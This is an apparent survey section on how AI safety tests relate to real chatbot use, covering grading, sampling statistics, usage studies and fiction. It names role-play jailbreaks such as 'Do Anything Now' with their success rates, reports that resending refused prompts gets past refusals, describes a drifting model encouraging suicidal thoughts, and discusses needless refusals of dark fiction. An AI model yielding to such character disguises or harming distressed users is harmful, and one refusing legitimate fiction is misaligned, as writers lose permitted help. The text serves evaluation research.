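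Another OpenAI test uses automated attackers that adapt to the model's answers over several turns. The model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all *n* attempts. If a model had a 99% chance of resisting each attempt, and the attempts were independent, it would have only a 37% chance of resisting all of 100 attempts. This standard is sensible for a persistent attacker, but it is a poor measure of how often an ordinary user gets a harmful reply.

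Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports results for both single messages and longer conversations. It has further sections on child safety, suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, political bias and elections. The tests include a public set from 2022, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, alongside private ones. The card for Claude Opus 5 added a set of multi-turn election tests, on which Anthropic found that Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline replies than Opus 4.8.

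Both companies test more than isolated questions, but longer conversations are harder to find in public test sets. *MultiBreak* (2026) criticises existing multi-turn jailbreak sets as either small extensions of single-turn sets or synthetic prompts with limited coverage.

### Removing duplicates and choosing a grader

Real traffic contains many repeated prompts, including one jailbreak prompt that appears 3,903 times in WildChat. A test maker would sensibly keep a single copy, since the others would add cost and little information about the model's weaknesses. But the number of copies affects how often a model gives harmful replies in production, because if the prompt works on a new model, every copy may get one.

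Makers rarely remove duplicates across sets. *MultiBreak* points out that some newer single-turn sets overlap because they build on older ones. The share of new datasets that reuse old data rose from 23.3% in 2023 to 57.6% in 2024. A model that does well on five sets may have answered some of the same prompts several times.

The makers then have to decide what counts as a failure. In AdvBench, an attack succeeds if the model carries out the harmful request. The criteria affect the measured harm rate, so scores can be compared only if the same grader produced them. When Williams and colleagues compared several GPT-5 models, they had to recalculate the original GPT-5's scores because OpenAI had since changed its graders.

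Graders can also rate a reply as safe when the model was simply unable to comply. Gaikwad ran HarmBench prompts in several languages on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and dropped the copyright questions from the results. The model would reproduce song lyrics in English but not in Yoruba, because it couldn't write fluent Yoruba lyrics. A grader that checks only for copied lyrics would have rated the Yoruba replies safer.

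Automatic grading is harder when a message only hints at its meaning. Yu and colleagues built a small test on teenagers' mental health and compared a language model's grades with an expert's on 30 items. The grades matched exactly on 77% of the items, and most mismatches occurred where the expert had inferred an unstated meaning. Thirty items are too few for a precise figure, but the result suggests why a test maker who relies on automatic grading might prefer prompts that state the harm openly, even though a distressed person might not state it that way.

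### Why random prompts find so few failures

The strongest reason for choosing hard prompts is that failures in ordinary traffic are rare. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 produced disallowed self-harm content in 3.7 of every 100,000 turns. In a random sample the size of AdvBench, the expected number of such failures is

**520 × 3.7 / 100,000 ≈ 0.02**

A tester would need about 50 samples of that size to expect one failure. Ten failures would still not be many to learn from, and the tester would need about 270,000 turns to expect that many.

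Comparing two models takes even more prompts. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. By the same method, detecting a fall from 3.7 to 1.85 per 100,000 would take about a million turns per model.

Selecting difficult prompts lets testers find enough failures to study without running an unmanageable number of prompts. GPT-5.4 failed on 1.3% of OpenAI's Challenging Prompts for self-harm, about 350 times its rate in real traffic. At that rate, a tester can expect about seven failures from 520 prompts and ten from about 770. Engineers can then read the failures and try to fix their causes.

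This argument is now weaker for a company with a lot of traffic, because language models can do the grading. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, but even samples of that size miss the rarest failures.

A useful test prompt has to help separate safer models from more dangerous ones, and a difficult prompt doesn't always do that. Kaur imagines an expert who attacks a model, adapting to its replies. The whole campaign succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against a safe one, so a failed campaign is nine times as likely with the safe model. An ordinary test would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to provide equally strong evidence that a model's harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. If the expert succeeded 90% of the time against both models, a failed campaign would be no evidence of which one the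 expert had faced. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a high rate of successful attacks is a poor measure of a test's quality.

### What no failures can show

Suppose a model gets through a test of *n* prompts without a single failure. If its true harm rate is *p* and the prompts are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit on *p* with 95% confidence is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

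**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n**

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. It gives Kaur's limit of 0.57% for the 520 AdvBench prompts, which is about 150 times GPT-5.4's self-harm rate in real traffic. To show a rate is below 3.7 per 100,000, a tester would need about 81,000 independent prompts from that traffic with no failures.

Prompts that share a template are not independent. If a model refuses "Write a tutorial on how to pick a lock", it will probably also refuse the same sentence about a car door, so the second refusal adds little. The usual correction is the design effect:

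**design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ**

Here *m* is the average number of prompts in a family, and ρ measures how much more similar the results within a family are than chance would produce. At ρ = 0 the prompts are independent, and at ρ = 1 every prompt in a family gives the same result. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, roughly the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative.

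Kaur uses ρ = 0.1 as an illustration. With ten prompts per family, the design effect is 1.9, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent prompts, and the upper limit rises from 0.57% to about 1.1%. With 25 per family, the design effect is 3.4, the effective sample size is 153 and the limit is about 2%. These are not measured values for AdvBench. Using an effective sample size in the rule of three is also an approximation, and Kaur recommends a statistical model that includes the families directly.

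The loss can be very large in big templated sets. HolisticBias has almost 17,700 cases for each of its 26 sentence patterns. Even if ρ were only 0.01, its 459,800 cases would give about as much information as 2,600 independent ones. Adding more descriptions to the same patterns would hardly raise that number, because it cannot exceed 26 divided by ρ, which is 2,600 here.

Taking several replies to the same prompt creates a similar problem. Kaur gives the example of Claude 2, an older model that Anthropic tested on 328 prompts with five replies each. Anthropic reported that the model did worse than a standard refusal on four prompts, or 1.2%. But users see individual replies, and the report doesn't give the number of harmful replies among the 1,640.

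A developer can deliberately select hard prompts and still estimate how often a model fails in real use, provided the developer knows how likely each real prompt was to be selected. For rare failures, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily, then correcting for the extra sampling. This correction can't work for prompts that researchers invented, because those prompts had no known probability of being selected from real traffic.

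Suppose a classifier flags 1% of turns as risky. The developer grades 5,000 random flagged turns and 5,000 random unflagged ones, and finds 50 failures among the flagged turns and none among the unflagged. The flagged turns fail 1% of the time, so they add about 10 failures per 100,000 turns overall. By the rule of three, the unflagged turns could fail up to 0.06% of the time, which would add as many as 59 per 100,000. To narrow the estimate, the developer should grade more unflagged turns.

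## What people ask chatbots for

Most people who open ChatGPT want advice, facts or help with text. Chatterji and colleagues give the most detailed figures, based on a core sample of about 1.1 million consumer conversations from 2024 and 2025. OpenAI says the full study covered 1.5 million.

### Topics on ChatGPT

Three broad topics make up nearly 80% of messages. Their shares shifted a good deal in about a year.

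| Broad topic | Typical requests | Mid-2024 | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | A study plan, a workout, how to fix something | 29% | 29% |
| Seeking information | Facts about a person, a recipe, a product to buy | 14% | 24% |
| Writing | Editing an email, translating, summarizing | 36% | 24% |
| Technical help | Programming, calculations, data analysis | nearly 12% | 5% |

The figures for writing and seeking information come from United Nations University, and the steady share for practical guidance comes from the Harvard Gazette. The summary *What ChatGPT Users Want* gives averages for the whole period, which differ from these figures: 28.3% for practical guidance, 28.1% for writing and 21.3% for seeking information. Writing can therefore rank first, second or joint second, depending on the months chosen.

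Requests for practical guidance differ from requests for information because the answer depends on the person asking. The economist David Deming, who co-wrote the study, gave the Gazette the example of a 65-year-old who has hurt a hamstring and wants stretches. If the user doesn't like the answer, they can say so and get another.

The narrower categories are also ordinary. Editing or critiquing the user's own text accounts for 10.6% of messages, tutoring and teaching for 10.2%, translation for 4.5%, and computer programming for 4.2%. In about two-thirds of writing requests, the user supplies the text and asks the model to change it. Relationships and personal reflection make up only 1.9% of messages, although an earlier ranking based on online forum posts put therapy and companionship first among uses of generative AI. People are probably more likely to post about conversations that mattered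 to them than about routine tasks such as correcting a cover letter.

Non-work messages grew from 53% to more than 70% of all messages. More than two-thirds of that growth came from changes in use within groups of people who had signed up at the same time, so new kinds of users account for only a minority of it. A sample of real requests can therefore go out of date within a year even if a product keeps the same users.

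A category's share of requests can fall while the number of requests in it grows. ChatGPT handled 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and 2.6 billion a year later. Technical help lost more than half its share, but the number of technical messages more than doubled. If the model's harm rate on those messages stayed the same, the number of harmful replies also more than doubled.

### Asking, doing and expressing

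Chatterji and colleagues call requests for information or advice "asking" and requests for an output, such as a letter or some code, "doing". They call messages "expressing" when the user wants neither and is only chatting, reflecting or playing. Over the period, 49% of messages were asking, 40% doing and 11% expressing. Asking had reached about 52% by July 2025.

The split between asking and doing only loosely matches the topic of the message. About 90% of messages seeking information are asking, as are about 70% of those seeking practical guidance, while requests for technical help divide evenly between asking and doing. Mistakes in responding to the two can also harm different people. Bad advice mostly hurts the person who follows it, but a mistranslated medicine label can hurt someone who never used the chatbot.

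### What changed by 2026

Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026), citing OpenAI's Signals statistics, reports that the share of work use on consumer plans fell steadily from July 2024 to December 2025. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that the balance between work and other use followed past trends. OpenAI adds that technical work is probably moving to Codex, its coding agent, which the Signals statistics leave out. Programming's small share of ChatGPT messages therefore doesn't reliably show how much people use OpenAI's models for code.

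After OpenAI released a new image generator in April 2026, multimedia requests rose to 7.8% of messages worldwide and to more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Text-only test sets and text-only logs such as WildChat can't cover these requests.

Google published its first comparable study, *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026), in July 2026. It covers 14.65 million interactions from two weeks in April with the Gemini app, Google's AI search mode and the unpaid Gemini API. Over 86% of the conversational use was unrelated to work. The researchers compared the American conversational use with a national survey of how people spend their time, and found that government services and civic obligations made up almost twenty times as large a share of the use as of people's time. Search Engine Journal lists health,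 money, legal questions and shopping among the other subjects with a much larger share of use than of time.

These factors compare the number of questions on a subject with the hours people spend on it, so they don't show the subject's share of traffic. Most people spend very little time on tax forms, so even a modest number of questions produces a large ratio. The finding still matters for safety, because a wrong answer on these subjects can make someone lose a benefit or miss a legal deadline. Iscenko and colleagues also found that nearly half of medical, legal, financial and government questions came outside nine-to-five hours. That is about the share expected if people asked evenly through a 16-hour day, but many users would have no professional to check the answer with at those times.

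Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in a study also titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete chat histories, which contained 202,590 conversations up to February 2026. Personal use made up 55–64% of conversations in each country. The share of expressive conversations grew from a few percent to roughly a fifth or more, compared with 11% in OpenAI's earlier global figures. All the participants did paid online piecework, and two-thirds were men, so the results represent that group better than the four countries as a whole.

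The two researchers also derived topics from the data instead of using only OpenAI's labels. Health and wellness stood out in India and Brazil, and religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan. OpenAI's "practical guidance" category can include both a question about symptoms and one about religious practice. Grouping them loses important detail for anyone estimating harm, because the two require different knowledge and different tests.

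### Do people change, or does the crowd?

People's requests change as they keep using a chatbot, so developers who want a representative test need to know how quickly to replace it. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), six months after signing up, people send 50% more messages a day and have tried twice as many distinct tasks. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that its participants moved over time towards more sensitive topics such as health and mental health.

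Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a chatbot attached to a search engine, during six months of 2024 and found that individual habits barely changed. The overall mix of requests shifted mainly because new users behaved differently from earlier ones.

Part of this disagreement comes from differences in measurement. OpenAI counts every kind of task a person has ever tried, a number that can only go up. Someone who asks for recipes every day and once tries a translation doubles their count without changing their habits. But the growth in personal use that Chatterji and colleagues found among existing users is harder to explain this way. People may have grown more used to ChatGPT than to Bing Copilot, whose users often wanted a quick search result.

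### The service makes a large difference

Claude.ai use looked more technical than ChatGPT use in 2024. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on a million conversations, the largest group of tasks was web and mobile app development, at over 10%. Education accounted for more than 7% and business strategy and operations for nearly 6%. These shares come from clusters, so they aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's fixed categories, but app development's share alone was more than twice that of all programming on ChatGPT.

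What people ask for differs even between Microsoft's own products. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) reports that text editing made up almost a quarter of the use of Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which is aimed at office workers, while general information questions made up about 10%. On Bing Copilot, simple lookups were by far the most common use.

Hicke and Tomlinson ran the same classifier on Bing Copilot and WildChat, which makes the two easier to compare. For each, the table gives the share of conversations at the start and end of the period they studied.

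| What the user wanted | Bing Copilot, start | Bing Copilot, end | WildChat, start | WildChat, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To look up a simple fact | 62.4% | 49.2% | 32.2% | 16.6% |
| To research something more complex | 12.7% | 19.2% | 22.7% | 11.3% |
| To have text written | 6.1% | 11.6% | 22.8% | 55.3% |

By the end, requests for text were nearly five times as common in WildChat as on Bing Copilot. Both were labelled the same way, so the labelling method can't explain the gap. WildChat's traffic looked most like that of Copilot's heaviest users, and Hicke and Tomlinson warn against treating it as typical. Many WildChat users asked ChatGPT to write prompts for image generators, which probably explains part of the difference. LMSYS-Chat-1M is also unusual in having many messages that probe the models themselves.

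Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, applied OpenAI's published labels to 37,845 Australian conversations from WildChat. They classed 74.8% as "doing", compared with 39.8% in the Signals data. They interpret this partly as a sign that Australians use ChatGPT to get tasks done, but note that the comparison is not controlled. The difference seems more likely to come from WildChat's unusual users, since its conversations also differ greatly from Bing Copilot's when the same classifier labels both.

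Their results over time also warrant caution. Self-expression stayed below 10% of the Australian conversations through most of 2023 and 2024, then reached 60% in June 2025. Ma and colleagues suggest that people were growing used to more personal conversations. However, Hicke and Tomlinson traced the spikes in WildChat's later traffic to near-identical prompts that appear to come from programs, and they excluded all data after August 2024 from their main analysis. A few heavy users or scripts could produce a jump of this size in a sample from one country.

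### How much of it is coding?

Estimates of the share of conversations that involve coding vary even for the same dataset. Zhao and colleagues found 6.7% in a sample of 1,000 English WildChat conversations, while Tamkin and colleagues found 15–25% across the datasets they compared, which included WildChat. Sampling error can't explain the gap, since the margin of error for a random sample of 1,000 would be only about 1.6 percentage points.

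The labels are the more likely cause. Ma and colleagues used OpenAI's category for computer programming and got 6.07%, close to the result from Zhao and colleagues even though the years and users were different. A fixed category like this leaves out related requests, such as help with a spreadsheet formula or advice on choosing a database. Clusters can easily include these, because an analyst decides afterwards which clusters count as coding. Both counts are valid, but they measure different things.

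A developer building a representative test of 10,000 prompts would include 420 about programming based on OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT, or 2,500 based on the highest figure from the Clio study.

The split between work and personal use depends just as much on how the categories are defined. Ma and colleagues counted academic tasks as work, while Roy Chowdhury and Garimella kept coursework separate and found it about as common as work. Personal use made up 55–64% of the conversations in the second study, so work alone must have accounted for roughly a fifth. Instructing a classifier to count coursework as work could therefore double the work share to about two-fifths.

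Counting turns instead of conversations can reverse a ranking. In the Australian data, translation made up 9.06% of conversations and tutoring 5.85%. But tutoring conversations averaged 3.13 turns and translation conversations 1.35, so tutoring produced about 50% more turns and has more effect on a production rate measured per 100,000 turns.

### When ordinary help goes wrong

However one labels them, most requests on general consumer chatbots are for advice, explanation or work on a text. When a reply to such a request does harm, it is usually because the reply is wrong, or right for most people but wrong for this user, and rarely because it reveals dangerous information. The 65-year-old with the sore hamstring might get stretches that would help a mild strain but worsen a tear. A grader who checks only for forbidden content, or only for whether the model refused, would pass that reply.

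*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) measured how often AI assistants fail at ordinary requests. Its sample was 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, drawn after removing immediate refusals and anything tagged as adversarial, explicit or too unclear to classify. This sample is close to the everyday use that safety tests leave out.

In their method, three language models first tag each turn with signals from a list of 63, such as the user expressing frustration or the AI acknowledging a correction. Claude Opus 4.6 then reads a short report of those signals, without the conversation itself, and judges whether something went wrong and whether the user showed any sign of noticing. It found a failure in 62,557 conversations. The user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of those and gave one in 12%. The other 9% were mixed.

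The most common pattern is what Potts and Sudhof call the walkaway, in which the user abruptly leaves after a poor reply. Next come two patterns that bear more directly on harm:

- In a silent mismatch, the model pursues a different goal from the user's, but plausibly enough that neither corrects it.
- In a confidence trap, the model gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it, often because the answer includes specific details or real-sounding sources.

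The exact failure rate is somewhat uncertain. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of conversations when they judged from the same report of signals, but on only 86% when they read the conversations directly. Both models could also be wrong when they agree. Walkaways are particularly hard to judge because satisfied people also leave without saying anything.

The failure rates are also hard to reconcile. Single-turn conversations made up 63% of the sample, and in a separate sample of 2,000 of these, 41.7% of the original replies failed. For the overall failure rate to reach 63%, well over 90% of the longer conversations would have to contain a failure. That is possible if the annotator counts every small misstep in a long exchange, but "failure" would then be a very broad term.

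Potts and Sudhof tested whether newer models do better by sending those 2,000 requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10% for the newer models, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. The improvement is too large to dismiss, but Opus 4.6 graded all the replies, including its own, and may share some of the other models' blind spots.

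Some of the underlying signals improved less than the overall rate. The original models answered without asking a needed question in 39.5% of cases, and Sonnet 4.6 still did so in 21.7%. Silent assumptions about what the user meant fell only from 15.8% to 10%. These habits are riskier when the right advice depends on the user's age, other medicines or country of residence than when someone wants a limerick.

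The study doesn't grade the severity of failures, so its failure rate is not a rate of harmful replies. But even a small harmful fraction would matter. Suppose a model fails on 10% of ordinary requests and one failure in 1,000 does real harm. That would be 10 harmful replies per 100,000 turns, compared with the 3.7 per 100,000 that Williams and colleagues found for disallowed self-harm content from GPT-5.4. The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, so the result isn't an estimate, but it shows how much could depend on a number that refusal tests don't measure.

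Developers can't count on users to report these failures. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where programmers can see at once that a program has crashed. Someone who gets bad advice about a rash or a tenancy agreement may not find out until weeks later, or may never connect the outcome with the chatbot.

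## Fiction and role-play

Fiction in safety tests is usually a way to disguise a harmful request. For example, a tester who wants to know whether a model will explain how to make a poison might ask for a scene in which a chemist explains it. Most people who ask a chatbot for a story want to read it. This difference matters more on some services than on others. Estimates of how much traffic is fiction range from about 7% to over 60%, even for the same collection of conversations.

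### How common fiction is

The highest figure is misleading because it combines fiction with practical writing. Zhao and colleagues put 61.9% of a sample of 1,000 English WildChat conversations under "assisting/creative writing", a label that applies to both cover letters and romance stories. In *WILDVIS*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) mapped English conversations by similarity of meaning and found that story generation fell into a separate region from help with writing such as emails.

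The share of requests counted as fiction or role-play is smaller when the label is narrower. For *Consent in Crisis* (2024), the Data Provenance Initiative, a group that audits AI training data, had GPT-4o label 1,000 WildChat conversations. Over 30% asked for creative work such as stories, role-play or poems, and 12% were sexual role-play.

Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) found in *AI Fiction in the Wild* that users asked for fiction in 34% of the 573,453 English conversations in the first WildChat release. They counted anything imaginative, including a question about how *Game of Thrones* would change if one character behaved differently. A search for words like "story" and "script" gave almost the same total, 35%, but the two methods overlapped by only about half. Similar totals are therefore weak evidence that two studies counted the same thing.

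About 2% of fiction users accounted for more than 80% of the fiction conversations. Without those conversations, fiction's share of all conversations would have been about 9% instead of 34%. When Gupta and colleagues counted one conversation per user, the share was 7.1%. A developer estimating a production rate needs the share of all conversations, because any conversation can contain a harmful reply. But that share could change a lot if a few hundred people moved to another site.

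*The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) used the larger WildChat-4.8M and a stricter definition that excludes plain role-play. Its classifier labelled 10.8% of English prompts of at least 20 words as requests for a story. In a check on 100 prompts, the classifier found every story request, but 22% of the prompts it labelled as story requests were something else. Correcting for that would lower the share to about 8.4%.

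Role-play is much more prominent on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models from different companies. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) report in *State of AI* that role-play made up about 52% of the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) handled by open-weight models, which anyone can download. These models handled about a third of all OpenRouter tokens by late 2025, so their role-play came to roughly 17% of the total.

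Counting tokens favours long conversations. An app normally sends the model the whole conversation again with each new message. Suppose each turn adds 500 tokens. A single question then uses 500 tokens, while a 40-turn scene uses

**500 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 410,000**

The scene counts as one conversation or 40 turns, but it uses 820 times as many tokens as the question.

OpenRouter's role-play category is also unusual because it includes everything that Google's text classifier labels as adult, whether or not anyone is playing a role, and leaves out many stories, which are counted as creative writing. OpenRouter runs the classifier on at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, and only on a small sample from users who accept the analysis in return for a discount.

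| Source | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | WildChat conversations labelled "assisting/creative writing" | 61.9% |
| Gupta and colleagues | WildChat conversations asking for anything imaginative | 34% |
| Gupta and colleagues | The same, with one conversation per user | 7.1% |
| *Consent in Crisis* | WildChat conversations asking for creative work | over 30% |
| Deshmukh and colleagues | WildChat-4.8M prompts asking for a story | 10.8% |
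| Aubakirova and colleagues | Open-weight tokens on OpenRouter labelled as role-play | about 52% |

### Companions

Some people talk to the same invented character for months. Gupta and colleagues report that Character.AI, an app for creating and chatting with characters, has more than 20 million monthly users, over half of them Generation Z or younger. Apps like this can run on a large developer's model through its API, but neither the 2024 Clio study nor OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT covers API traffic.

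Companionship looks less common on general assistants. OpenAI classified 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as relationships and personal reflection, but this figure may understate companionship, because messages to a companion about football or dinner would probably get a different topic label.

Gupta and colleagues note that recent reports from OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention erotic fiction, and suspect that the companies counted it under a general writing category. Tamkin and colleagues describe a cluster of Claude users who asked it to run tabletop adventure games, but don't give the cluster's share. The share of fiction on the largest commercial assistants is therefore unknown, and WildChat probably overstates the erotic part because its visitors are anonymous.

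### Disguises and real stories

Testers have good reason to worry about role-play, which can make models much more likely to give harmful answers. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) took 1,100 prompts from a set of role-play jailbreaks, each of which combined a harmful question with instructions to play a character likely to answer it. Three open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 gave harmful answers to between 65.3% and 88.5% of the prompts. Without the character instructions, they gave harmful answers to between 0.5% and 4.5% of the questions.

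WildChat users also sent role-play jailbreaks, often as exact copies of prompts found online. Zhao and colleagues counted the seven most prominent.

| Prompt | Uses | Users | Replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 61.8% |
| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 15.8% |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 68.3% |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 65.9% |
| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 60.8% |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 38.4% |
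| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 71.2% |

The most common prompt asks for interactive erotic fiction, and NsfwGPT and EroticaChan appear to have the same purpose, judging by their names. These three prompts account for about two-thirds of the 9,845 uses. People who used the most common prompt did so an average of about 18 times, compared with about four for Do Anything Now. This repeated use looks more like people returning for new scenes than trying to extract one dangerous fact.

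The last column is a poor measure of how well the models resisted. A jailbreak counted as successful if either of two automatic classifiers flagged the reply. Those classifiers detect content such as sexual, violent or hateful language, so they catch erotica easily but could miss harmful instructions written in a calm tone. Do Anything Now may have a low rate partly because people used it to ask for other kinds of content.

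Most story requests contain no jailbreak. Deshmukh and colleagues traced how people revised their story prompts, and only about 7% of the edits were to prompts containing a jailbreak. People mostly changed the plot. One user in the first WildChat release made more than 30 similar requests about a news editor who travels back to 1994 to stop her parents' forced marriage, and in some versions her scarf is magical.

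These prompts are also longer than a typical test question, with a median of 114 words. About 43.5% are explicit, meaning they contain sexual, fetish or body-humour content. Models refused about 23% of the explicit prompts and 1.9% of the others, so explicit prompts accounted for roughly nine in ten refusals.

After a refusal, 17% of users' next prompts were the same text sent again within two hours, compared with 8% after other replies. For the average user, these repeats got past the refusal about 36% of the time. Among users who tried both a new conversation and the original one, repeats worked 28% of the time in the new conversation and 7% in the original. A test that grades one reply per prompt would record the first refusal and miss any later success.

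### What a grader has to decide

A grader has to separate what a passage depicts from what a reader could do with it. A murder scene can be horrifying without being any use as a guide. Working instructions for making something dangerous can also appear in a cheerful laboratory scene. One sensible check is to remove the characters and plot and ask whether the rest would help someone do harm.

Counting refusals doesn't show whether a role-play reply is harmful. In an experiment in *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025), a model played Michael Scott, the hapless manager from the sitcom *The Office*. When asked how to snipe a local politician, it took "snipe" to mean "snipping" and talked about exposing the politician's lack of connection with the public. A grader that looked only for a refusal would mark this reply as a failure, although it gives no help with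 an assassination.

Whether a passage is acceptable can depend on the characters' ages, which the prompt may not state. About half of the fiction that Gupta and colleagues found was fanfiction, so a grader may need to know the original book or game. The most prolific user in their data began thousands of versions of a scene in which a character from a video game about high-school students goes into labour. The excerpt they print isn't sexual, but a grader would have to recognize the setting and check that the scene didn't become sexual in later turns.

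The same love scene could pass one developer's safety test and fail another's, because developers have different rules on sexual content. *Consent in Crisis* cites a review of 30 developers' policies, some of which banned erotic content, nudity or sexual fetishes outright. OpenAI's rules at the time barred sexual content involving minors, but it was unclear whether they covered all sexual role-play between adults. OpenAI's description of GPT-4 also treated erotic material differently from sexual content with literary or medical value.

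A developer's policy on sexual fiction can greatly change the rate of violations it measures in production. In the data from Deshmukh and colleagues, requests for explicit stories made up about 4.7% of prompts, and models didn't refuse 77% of them. If each of these replies was explicit, that would be about 3,600 per 100,000 prompts. A developer that bans all explicit content would count every one as a violation, while one that allows erotica about adults would count far fewer. For comparison, GPT-5.4's rate for disallowed self-harm content was 3.7 per 100,000. WildChat isn't typical, but a combined rate of harm could easily reflect a company's policy on erotica more than anything else.

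A strict policy may also change who uses the model. Closed models' share of role-play tokens on OpenRouter fell from about 70% in May 2025 to 42% late that year. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open models attract role-play because they have fewer content filters, though price may matter too. If filters are the reason, a developer could lower its production rate partly by driving users to other models.

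### What happens in a long scene

Models don't always stay in character, and their willingness to answer harmful questions can change as they fall out of it. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested this with seven models, eight fictional characters and dialogues of more than 100 rounds. In some dialogues the user interviewed the character, and in others the user asked for ordinary help, such as a travel plan. The researchers cut each dialogue at ten evenly spaced points, including the start and the end, and added test questions there to compare answers to the same question after different amounts of conversation.

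At the start of the dialogues, models playing a character answered more harmful questions than the same models without one. As the dialogues went on, they returned towards their usual behaviour and refused more of those questions. In the interviews they also refused more harmless ones. One model playing a character from a drama about witches at first gave advice on staging a massacre for a TV show, but after 102 rounds it refused. This change would look like an improvement to a grader counting only harmful answers, even though it would make the assistant less useful to a screenwriter.

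Two other papers describe drift. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports that over 100 turns, models told to be sarcastic became less adversarial and models told to be cold became warmer. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier work that found significant drift within eight rounds. This may happen because the instructions make up a shrinking share of the text the model is working from.

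Models can also drift the other way. Lu and colleagues studied models that started as ordinary assistants with no assigned character. They recorded the models' internal activity, which is a long list of numbers, as the models gave normal replies and as they played hundreds of roles. They then subtracted the average for the roles from the average for normal replies and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A model's position along this axis shows roughly how much it is behaving like its usual self.

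In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near their usual position when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of their own nature. In one case, a model talking to a simulated user in distress eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. This is worrying for companion apps, because emotional conversations are part of their appeal.

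A model doesn't become harmful just because it plays a role far from its usual assistant persona. Lu and colleagues had one model play 275 roles and then asked it harmful questions. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the ordinary assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon. A safety test would therefore miss some of the risk if it left out villains, and exaggerate it if it used only villains.

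The researchers also tried to hold models near their usual position with a method called activation capping. If *h* is the model's internal activity at one layer, *v* is the Assistant Axis and τ is the lowest position allowed, the method replaces *h* with

**h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)**

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along the axis. If it falls below τ, the method raises it to τ, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Capping several layers at once cut harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. None of those tests measured how well the model could play a character, the ability capping seems most likely to damage.

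The two sets of experiments are compatible. A model told to play a vampire starts far from its usual behaviour and tends to return to it, while a model with no assigned role starts with its usual behaviour and can be drawn away from it. Neither result shows how often a real story turns harmful by small steps. Luz de Araujo and colleagues inserted questions unrelated to the preceding dialogue. Lu and colleagues describe slow escalation as one cause of bad behaviour in their case studies, but they didn't measure how often it happens in real use.

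Only 3.7% of WildChat conversations go beyond ten turns, so very long scenes are rare. Story writers in the dataset often revise a prompt and start a new conversation. The model then has no earlier scene to drift from, and the first reply matters most for these users. Companion apps that keep one conversation going for months need tests with much longer histories.

### Whether to test fiction separately

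The main argument for testing fiction separately is that its share of traffic varies so much between services. Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 0.1% of fiction requests and 0.02% of all other requests. If fiction is 7% of traffic, the model gives about 26 harmful replies per 100,000 requests. At 34%, the same model gives about 47. A developer that measured the two rates separately could recalculate the total for each service, which a single average rate wouldn't allow.

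Separate results would also show needless refusals. A model that refused every dark scene could do well on disguised requests but would be useless to a crime writer.

The main argument against judging fiction more leniently is that anyone can turn a request into fiction. If testers were more lenient, a developer might train its model to be lenient too, and attackers would only need to add a character. Results from role-play jailbreaks show how much this can help attackers. Fiction is also hard to define, since two reasonable ways of finding it in WildChat overlapped by only half.

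A working recipe for nerve gas is equally dangerous in a thriller and in a list of steps, so the same rule should apply to both. Results for fiction can still be reported separately. Erotica, violence and needless refusals need criteria written for fiction, and developers should publish those criteria with the scores so that readers can see which policy the scores are based on.

Such a test should also use requests like those people actually write. Deshmukh and colleagues built a system that makes small changes to a story prompt, based on the kinds of edits they saw in WildChat. They measured how much the system's edits and real edits changed the wording and meaning of both the prompt and the resulting story. On average, the system's edits were about half as far from the real ones on these measures as edits from a model simply told to make varied small changes. They designed the system to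 test storytelling, but a safety tester could use it to see whether a harmless change of setting or character makes a model refuse, or whether a series of small plot changes leads the model to write something it should have declined.

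## Coding agents and automated work

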